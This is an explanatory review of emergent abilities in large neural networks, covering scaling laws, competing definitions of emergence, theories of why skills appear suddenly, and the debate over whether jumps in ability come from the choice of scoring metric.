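# Emergent behaviour in large neural networks and how far it can be predicted

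## What emergence, unpredictability and opacity mean

A neural network is a mathematical formula containing a great many adjustable numbers. People train the network by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs, rather than choosing the numbers by hand. Large networks can translate, write software, describe photographs and steer robots, and some of what they do has surprised the people who built them. Researchers often call such behaviour "emergent", a word borrowed from the natural sciences and now used in several incompatible ways. People who use it tend to conflate three questions: whether a behaviour appears suddenly as networks grow, whether anyone could have forecast it, and whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

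### From random numbers to a working model

Language models are the best-studied case. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. Its adjustable numbers, the weights, start at random values, so its first predictions are useless. During training, a program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the correct token more probable, and the program changes each weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats this process with more text, and large models are trained on trillions of tokens.

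Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the network assigns the correct token a probability of one half, 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred, and zero if it is one. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

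Programmers write only the network's layout and the training procedure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in an explainer that the trained network still looks like billions or trillions of random numbers, and that its abilities are "discovered, not designed".

Training depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and small differences at the start can grow. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect as redrawing all the weights. A behaviour seen in a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

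### The basic scaling law

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of weights (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the total computation (C), measured in single arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token takes about six operations per weight, two for the prediction and four for the corrections, so C ≈ 6ND.

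A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or sometimes accuracy, from these quantities. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of weights cuts A/N^a by about a fifth, however big the model already is, and does not change E.

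Two models from that work show what the formula can and cannot predict. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the tokens, for roughly the same computation. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, a gap that can't be calculated from the formula. MMLU is a downstream task, meaning a test of something useful rather than a measure of training loss, and the arguments about surprising abilities are mostly about such tasks.

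The constants are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* concluded that many results based on the original estimates may need revision. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives a new fit to the Chinchilla data in which B is 2143.62, five times the old value, and b is 0.3672. The new constants still put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, hardly different from before, so quite different constants can evidently describe the same runs. Extrapolation is a harder test, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the formula weak at it, with errors that grew as the gap in computation widened.

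### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the loosest sense, a behaviour is emergent if no programmer wrote it in. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, as CSET says, so the word cannot distinguish one behaviour from another. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found that researchers use the word both for properties a model shows without explicit training and for properties it acquired from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni would simply call the second kind learned. They are sceptical of the stronger reading, in which a model does something that nothing in its training data prepared it for. To establish such a case, researchers would have to show that the data held no basis for the output, and they have no method for doing so.

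*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most used definition in the academic literature, and "emergent ability" has this meaning unless otherwise stated. The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

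The definition does not mention suddenness, but Wei and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb well above it. In the GPT-3 family of models, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. There was no model between the last two sizes, and Rogers and Luccioni suspect that testing intermediate sizes would often show a gradual rise instead of a leap. Other researchers dispute whether the leaps remain when scoring gives partial credit.

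Finally, "emergent" can mean that the makers did not expect the behaviour. This sense depends on the makers' expectations as well as on the model. ChatGPT can produce plausible, if often illegal, chess moves, which may surprise someone who doesn't consider how many chess games are on the web. But makers do misjudge their own systems. When GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of the same general design with 540 billion weights, managed the task without the redesign they had proposed.

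Wei and colleagues link these meanings by arguing that because smaller models lack the ability, nobody can predict it by extrapolating from their performance. This inference is sound when extrapolating means extending a flat line of scores, but it does not rule out a forecast based on some other measurement.

### The stricter sense in complexity science

Physicists and biologists mean something else by the word. Water consists of an enormous number of molecules, yet an engineer can predict how it flows from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and mass, and never think about a molecule. For Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, this is the heart of the matter. Emergence requires coarse-graining, which replaces a mass of small-scale detail with a few large-scale variables, and it requires that a shorter description in those variables still predicts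 the system. Abruptness is optional. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system goes through a phase transition, as water does when it freezes;
- the system makes use of compressed representations inside itself;
- it acquires new basic units for encoding regularities;
- what it acquired on one task works on different ones.

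They complain that papers on language models rarely show any of this. A jump in a test score shows a change in outward behaviour, but emergence in the strict sense depends on what happened inside the model. A computer program may fail every test until its programmer adds the last loop and then pass them all, but nobody would call that emergence.

Quartz produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed or trained it to. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because rich behaviour comes out of simple parts. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit a vast body of human writing. This makes emergence harder to establish, since an ability may come entirely from that writing. They consider the evidence incomplete for all the common claims of emergence, which concern jumps in ability with scale, abilities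 that nobody trained for, and internal "world models". The evidence is strongest for world models. A network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. But later researchers described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that the network relied on it to choose moves.

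This standard is stricter than some specialists would set. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, requires only novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, and adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík argues that neural networks already show genuine emergence, since the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network and to no single neuron. Krakauer and colleagues would still want to see the simpler description. Even researchers who agree on coarse-graining have no common measure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that the available mathematical criteria can rank the same system differently. The disagreement is partly about the word "emergence", but it seems right that a benchmark score alone cannot show that a network has reorganised internally, and that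 finding out requires examining the network's internals.

### Sudden, unpredictable, opaque

A behaviour is unpredictable when no stated method forecast it from information available beforehand. OpenAI forecast some results of its GPT-4 model from models that used a thousandth of the computation, while other test scores could not be extrapolated even from models that used half the computation. Rogers and Luccioni object to comparing these cases, because OpenAI knew its target test in advance and had worked to make the scaling predictable, whereas nobody had planned for the other tests.

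A network is opaque when people cannot state and check the internal causes of its behaviour. A network can be opaque without being secret, because someone with a copy can read every weight and follow every multiplication and still not know why the multiplications produce a correct translation.

These properties do not have to occur together. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task on which success appears suddenly but is neither unpredictable nor opaque. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, computes in successive layers, and it needs a minimum number of them to solve this task at a given difficulty. Anyone who knows the minimum can say in advance which networks will fail, and why. The task is artificial, so the result proves that such thresholds exist but not that they are common.

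Progress can also be unpredicted without being sudden. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. They expected scores to rise but underestimated how fast, as Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, more than a year early. This was not a sudden jump from chance level, because Gopher had already scored 60.0%.

Models in this field are commonly opaque without being unpredictable. The scaling law, which has five constants, gives a fair estimate of the loss of a model not much larger than those already trained, but it contains no information about how any of these models predicts a word.

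### Combined modalities and systems that change themselves

One claim that combines all of these ideas is that systems which combine several learned modalities and automatically reprogram themselves will behave unexpectedly, by a logic that even their designers cannot read.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or robot movement. A unified multimodal model is one network trained to handle several modalities with shared weights. A language model that sends requests to a separate image generator is not a unified model, because the two networks exchange messages but share no weights.

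"Automatic reprogramming" needs more care. Ordinary training already changes weights without a person writing each change, but people pick the data and decide when to start and stop. In a self-modifying system, what the system does determines what changes next. Most such systems are agents, models that take actions in steps to complete a task. van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. Such a system can change four things:

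- its weights, for instance by fine-tuning on examples that it produced;
- its memory, the stored notes that the harness feeds back into later prompts;
- its tools, when it writes a small program and keeps it for reuse;
- its workflow or code, when it edits the harness itself.

A system that rewrites only its notes, tools or harness code is easier to inspect than one that retrains itself, though the two may surprise people equally often. Notes, tools and harness code are text that an engineer can read and compare with yesterday's version, although the text may not reveal why the model wrote it. Retraining changes billions of numbers in the model's weights, and designers can't read the logic from those numbers as they can from text.

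The claim as a whole is too loose to test. It does break into parts that experiments can address:

| Part of the claim | Comparison that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Combining modalities produces new behaviour | A unified model against single-modality models with the same training computation | The separate models, linked together, do the same things |
| Self-modification produces unforeseen behaviour | One system with a component free to change, and the same system with it frozen | Written forecasts hold equally well for both |
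| The two reinforce each other | Four versions: neither feature, each one alone, and both | Surprises with both features do not exceed the two separate effects added up |
| Designers cannot read the logic | Researchers name an internal cause, alter it, and see whether behaviour changes as they said | The explanations pass, and still pass after the system has changed itself |

The claim that these systems will behave unexpectedly has to be tested against forecasts written down beforehand, since almost anything can look surprising or obvious in hindsight. Because the claim says "will", a single such system that behaved as forecast would refute it. The weaker claim that these systems surprise their makers more often than simpler ones do is more plausible but harder to test, because it requires measuring how often surprises occur across many systems and several random seeds.

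## Theories of why abilities appear suddenly

The Chinchilla formula describes a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, yet GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply between two neighbouring model sizes. These are compatible because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up a tiny part of it, so a network could suddenly learn addition with little change in its average loss. Several theories go further and try to explain why particular abilities appear when they do.

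### Skills learned whole

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs the k-th most frequently needed skill follows a power law, proportional to k^-(a+1).

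In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one skill, and lacking that skill adds the same amount to the loss, whichever skill it is. The loss above its floor is then proportional to the share of predictions whose skill the network has not yet learned. Once the network has learned n skills, that share is the sum of the frequencies of the remaining skills, which falls roughly as n^-a.

With a = 1, the first skill accounts for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The share that depends on unlearned skills is about 5.8% after the model has learned 10 skills and 0.6% after 100. The eleventh skill lowers this share by half a percentage point, so the total looks smooth on a graph even though it falls in separate jumps.

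If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss above the floor falls with model size N as N^-a. If the network must see a fixed number of examples of each skill to learn it, rarer skills need more text, and the loss above the floor falls with the amount of data D as D^-b, where b = a/(a+1).

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label naming a subtask. Each subtask had its own set of three bit positions, and the network had to determine whether the bits there contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were far more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss over all 500 followed a power law. So the mechanism can work if the data have the right structure.

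The results are less clear-cut for natural language. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each of these tokens depends on several skills, though they concede that a gradual underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Their suggestion may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve.

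They also checked this numerically. The Pythia models' loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. If a has that value, learning is far slower than in the example above, with 65% of predictions still lacking their skill after 100 skills, and the frequency of skills should fall with rank to the power −1.08. They grouped 10,000 tokens according to whether learning them would push the weights in similar directions, and treated each group as a skill. The slope they measured was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which agrees with the predicted −1.08 within that margin. But the check is weak, because the exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula would have implied −1.34, which agrees at least as well.

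The relation b = a/(a+1) gives a sharper test, because it requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. The original Chinchilla fit, with a = 0.34, implies b = 0.25, not far from the measured 0.28. Epoch AI's reanalysis of the same experiments gives a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, where the theory implies 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's rival "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, makes the two exponents equal. This fits published results better, though the model also fails for some frequency distributions.

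### Whether skills arrive whole, and in what order

If the theory is right, a smooth loss curve for a real language model should hide many sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looked for them by tracking the loss on individual examples and grouping those that behaved alike during training. It found many breakthroughs that are not visible in the average loss, in both natural language and artificial data.

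*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks gradually built up useful internal features while their performance remained poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. This is evidence that learning can be sudden, but not that skills are indivisible. If this pattern is common, a skill forms in stages and only its effect on the output is sudden.

The order in which a network learns skills depends on their difficulty as well as their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) ranks skills by frequency divided by difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, it may be easier for a network that has to compute x^8 to learn squaring first and apply it three times. In a bit-string task where some skills built on others, networks learned the basic skill first when questions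 about the composite one were 1.1 times as common. When those questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the composite skills before the basic ones. The theory's predicted exponents for model size were within 6% of the fitted ones, but its exponents for data were off by as much as 27%. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the order in which language models learn tasks. They tracked accuracy on 91 small tasks during the training of nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). Copying came first, then simple operations on text, and multi-step arithmetic came late. The orders agreed only when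 the accuracy threshold was fixed, not when it was a fraction of each model's best score. The quantization model predicts a shared order, but so would any theory in which models learn easy tasks before hard ones.

### Tasks that need several skills

An ability can also appear abruptly because it requires several skills at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple model. Suppose a network has probability p of learning any given skill at each step and never forgets one. After t steps it has learned a particular skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and all n skills that a task requires with probability

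(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model learns each skill independently, with a chance of p = 0.01 at each step, its chance of having a given skill is 63% after 100 steps, 95% after 300 and 99% after 500. For a task that needs ten skills, the chance of having them all is 1%, 60% and 94% at the same points. The ability to do the task therefore appears late and then improves steeply, even though the chance of having each skill rises gradually. The delay grows much more slowly than the number of skills. An even chance of success takes 69 steps for one skill, about 270 for ten and about 500 for a hundred.

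Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on coloured shapes, leaving out certain combinations, such as small blue triangles. The networks could not draw a small blue triangle until about the fortieth pass through the data, because they were slow to learn to change an object's colour. This illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for the multiplication rule, since the experimenters defined accuracy as the product of the scores for shape, colour and size. The pattern held only partly for photographs of faces, where one unfamiliar combination improved before the familiar ones.

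The theory would fail if networks regularly mastered composite tasks before their parts. Liu and colleagues built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple ones, for example by asking for the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters. Networks usually learned the composites after the components, but not always. In the exceptions, the network may still have had every skill it needed, because it may have solved the task in a way the experimenters did not design, as the networks in Minniti's bit-string task did. But if any solution is allowed, the theory is hard to test unless someone can say in advance which skills a network will use.

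Liu and colleagues also estimated the learning curves of held-out composite tasks from how similar the network's internal activity on those tasks was to its activity on others. On average, the estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so these estimates aren't yet forecasts in the sense used here.

The blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* applies the same reasoning to long chains of thought. If a solution has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the overall success rate from 12% to 82%. All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect on test results, but here the sudden improvement comes from the task itself, because a single false step makes a proof invalid.

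Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also study combinations of skills, but their theorem limits how late the combinations can appear. They use a graph to link each piece of text to the random set of skills needed to understand it. They assume that the network's excess loss, the part above the minimum possible, tracks its mistakes in understanding. Under a Chinchilla-like law, ten times the weights and ten times the data roughly halve the excess loss. They show that this increase raises the guaranteed performance on pairs of skills to the level previously guaranteed for single skills. A second increase of the same size does the same for sets of four.

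Competence on combinations of skills improves faster than one might expect. Ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion sets of four, so the training text cannot contain examples of them all, and a model that handles a fair fraction of them must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training. Arora and Goyal describe the improvement as gradual for most tasks. Their theory would be undermined if competence on pairs fell further behind competence on single skills than the theorem allows, but checking this requires a list of skills, which the theory does not specify. The theory also implies that, at the same loss, text demanding more skills per passage teaches more. Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested this.

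### Thresholds in the structure of the data

Researchers often compare sudden abilities to phase transitions such as freezing. Percolation theory makes the comparison exact enough to test. As random links between points accumulate, the points first form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of links, the clusters merge into one that spans much of the system.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained transformers on an invented language in which each entity can take only certain properties. A network trained on sentences that link "man" with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk", could follow these links to infer that lawyers may be stoic. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster of linked entities and properties forms at about √(E × K) links. For 100 entities and 400 properties, that is about 200 of the 40,000 possible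 pairs.

The theory therefore predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed before the network generalises to unseen pairs. Lubana and colleagues found this when the network composed sentences freely. The prediction failed when the same networks had to put scrambled sentences in order. The training needed for that task grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the properties meant eight times as much training. They have no explanation for that exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

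*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory to model where separate skills come from. Two neighbouring data points belong to the same cluster if one rule handles both. Near the percolation threshold, the data form many clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as one of Michaud's skills. Well above the threshold, a single cluster dominates, and a network improves by approximating one function more closely rather than by acquiring separate skills.

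Brill derives a = 1 at the threshold for data with many dimensions, which implies a data exponent of 0.5. Measured values for language models lie between 0.28 and 0.37, and Brill takes the gap to mean that these models could learn more efficiently. Because the theory describes an ideal learner, low measured exponents cannot refute it, but an exponent above 0.5 under ordinary random sampling would. Brill's simulations matched the theory, but they used a nearest-neighbour method on generated clusters, not a neural network on real data.

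Theorists can calculate the transition in a few simplified cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one in which a simplified form of attention is trained to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. It memorises the training problems when there are few kinds of them, but learns to solve new ones when there are many. The result holds in the limit where the size of the problems and the amount of data go to infinity together.

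*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence by whether performance approaches a limit as model size, data and training steps grow without bound, rather than by a sudden jump in ability. It derives conditions on a network's layers and concludes that designs like GPT-2 meet them while designs like GPT-1 do not. This conclusion can be checked, but the theory does not predict the size at which a model will learn to add.

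### Whether mathematics rules out prediction

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Two ideas from the theory of computation seem to rule out any such forecast.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Given a program P, one writes a new program that first runs P and, if P stops, goes on to behave like some program that has the property. The new program has the property only if P stops, so anyone who could decide the property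 could also decide whether P stops. (If programs that never stop have the property themselves, the same argument works for its opposite.)

A trained transformer performs a bounded number of operations for each token and then stops, unlike an arbitrary program, which may run forever. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Since that number is finite, an algorithm could settle any question about the network's next-token probabilities on these prompts by trying them all. This would take too much computation to run in practice, but Rice's theorem is only about whether such an algorithm exists. The theorem also doesn't rule out forecasts that are usually right, methods that sometimes return "don't know", or proofs about one particular network.

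The argument from undecidability is stronger for agents that write and run their own programs. With unlimited time and memory, such an agent could imitate any program, so no checker could correctly certify every such agent. Real agents, however, have finite memory and usually a time limit, and their designers can choose to build only systems they can analyse.

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after n steps with substantially less work than carrying out the n steps. Such computations exist, since the time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems can be solved within a given time but not in much less. The theorem does not show that training a neural network is one of them, which would take a separate proof.

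Even if training were irreducible in its details, its broad features could still be predictable. Training Chinchilla took roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, but a scaling law already fitted to other runs can estimate the final loss in a handful of operations. Different models also learn skills in a similar enough order that a finished run helps predict the next. A simpler model can also approximate a network's outputs. Minniti and colleagues replaced a small transformer that writes numbers out in words with a simplified model that had 36% as many parameters, and the two agreed on the most likely next token 85% of the time.

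*Emergent abilities and grokking* suggests that until someone has solved a complex task, people may not know which simpler steps it consists of, in which case they can't measure progress on those steps. They could then forecast the next model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

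## Comparing models of different sizes

The simplest way to look for abilities that appear suddenly is to give fully trained models of different sizes the same test and plot their scores. Researchers debated how to read such plots mainly between 2022 and 2024, and most of the models involved are now several generations old. Their scores don't show what AI can do in late 2026, but the disagreement about measurement applies to models of any age.

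### Jumps in the early plots

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that other groups had published. In many of the tests, the model received a few solved examples followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it, and looked for curves that stayed near chance and then rose. They set no numerical cut-off because they thought any cut-off would be as subjective as judging the curves by hand.

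On a mixture of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs to train. Google's 13 LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 69 billion weights and 10^23 FLOPs. The LaMDA models therefore needed about five times as much computation as the GPT-3 models before their scores rose.

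Another curve shows scores on MMLU's exam questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or fewer did no better than that. The largest Gopher and Chinchilla models scored 60.0% and 67.6%. But the next-largest model in each family had only 7.1 billion weights, and the largest was trained with 43 times as much computation in Gopher's case and 66 times as much in Chinchilla's. Scores really are flat at the low end, but the plot doesn't show whether they jumped or rose steadily across the gap.

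Many of the other cases came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 of them and fitted the definition of emergence on 67. Scores rose with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of those 67, and only with PaLM on the other 42. No model beat chance on another 45 tasks. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, including five on which larger models did worse.

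The type of task did little to predict which group it would fall into. Tasks involving analogies or words with several meanings were among the most likely to show a jump. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were relatively unlikely to show one, although some of the first known examples were in arithmetic. The sorting also depended partly on judgement. Wei and colleagues classed a task about the periodic table as smooth, but critics later used the same task as an example of a published emergent ability.

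Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers. In all six, the loss fell with size among the smaller models while their scores were still near chance, so these models were improving in a way that their scores didn't reflect. But jumps also appeared on some tasks under metrics that give partial credit, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation.

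### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers made the case that scoring explained most of it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of weights N as (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

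p = e^(−(c/N)^a)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that a test gives one point if all m tokens of an answer are right and nothing otherwise, a rule known as exact-match scoring. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

p^m = e^(−m(c/N)^a)

A gentler metric counts the wrong tokens, of which there are about m(1 − p). This number falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

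| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.904 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the average number of errors per answer from five to two and adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 56 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests, and a reader might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

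If every answer has three digits, the formula implies that GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Roughly doubling the model's size added 22 points to its accuracy per digit, and nearly four further doublings added 50. By this measure GPT-3 improved no faster after 13 billion weights than before, and the leap to 80% needs no special explanation. The calculation is rough because some of the sums have four digits and a token can hold more than one digit.

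The formula also assumes that errors in different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. When errors cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than the formula predicts, so the true curve is usually less steep.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sharp jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The improvement looked smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer. With more test questions,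 even the smallest model scored above chance under exact-match scoring. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if each token has a similar and independent chance of being right. These are good tests of the mechanism, but four models are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump, and the largest two differ 26-fold in size.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, only four showed any of the jumps that Wei had marked by hand. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems if most tasks use those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available.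 On tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

They also replied to Wei's finding about partial credit. Two of the metrics Wei used, BLEU and ROUGE, compare runs of words in the output with a reference text. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, for example from 5% to 10%, made such scores drop steeply, so these metrics can produce jumps too.

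Some of the remaining cases may be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which give up to 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the figure as roughly a million). Anyone who searches that many curves will find some that look abrupt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes how researchers deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" suddenly appeared. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when they had to classify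 every character in a sequence correctly to score a point. A third kind of network, trained on handwritten digits, showed the same pattern.

The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying change is gradual, but not that every jump in a language model arose this way. The paper says that some emergent abilities may be real. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

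### Answers to the metric argument

One reply is that users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For some BIG-bench tasks, such as unscrambling a word, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric. If successive models go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding, what users can do with them has changed, regardless of how the probability of each token changed.

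The metric argument is more about suddenness than predictability. Anyone who can forecast per-token accuracy can use the formula to calculate the expected exact-match score, however steeply that score rises. The argument is therefore most useful as advice to forecasters to track a quantity that changes early. Following that advice requires finding such a quantity, and for multiple-choice tests the obvious candidates can be misleading.

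The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives each of them 25% scores 0.75. A model that picks one option at random and gives it 100% scores 1.5 on average. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly with size from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident, without learning any of the answers.

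Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's average loss fell for both the right and the wrong options as model size increased, because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only around the size at which accuracy began to rise.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports a more extreme case from experiments run in January 2024. Across the OPT family of open models, the loss on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The test had only 250 questions, so it is weak evidence for a ceiling on what such models can learn, but it illustrates how loss can fall without the model choosing better answers.

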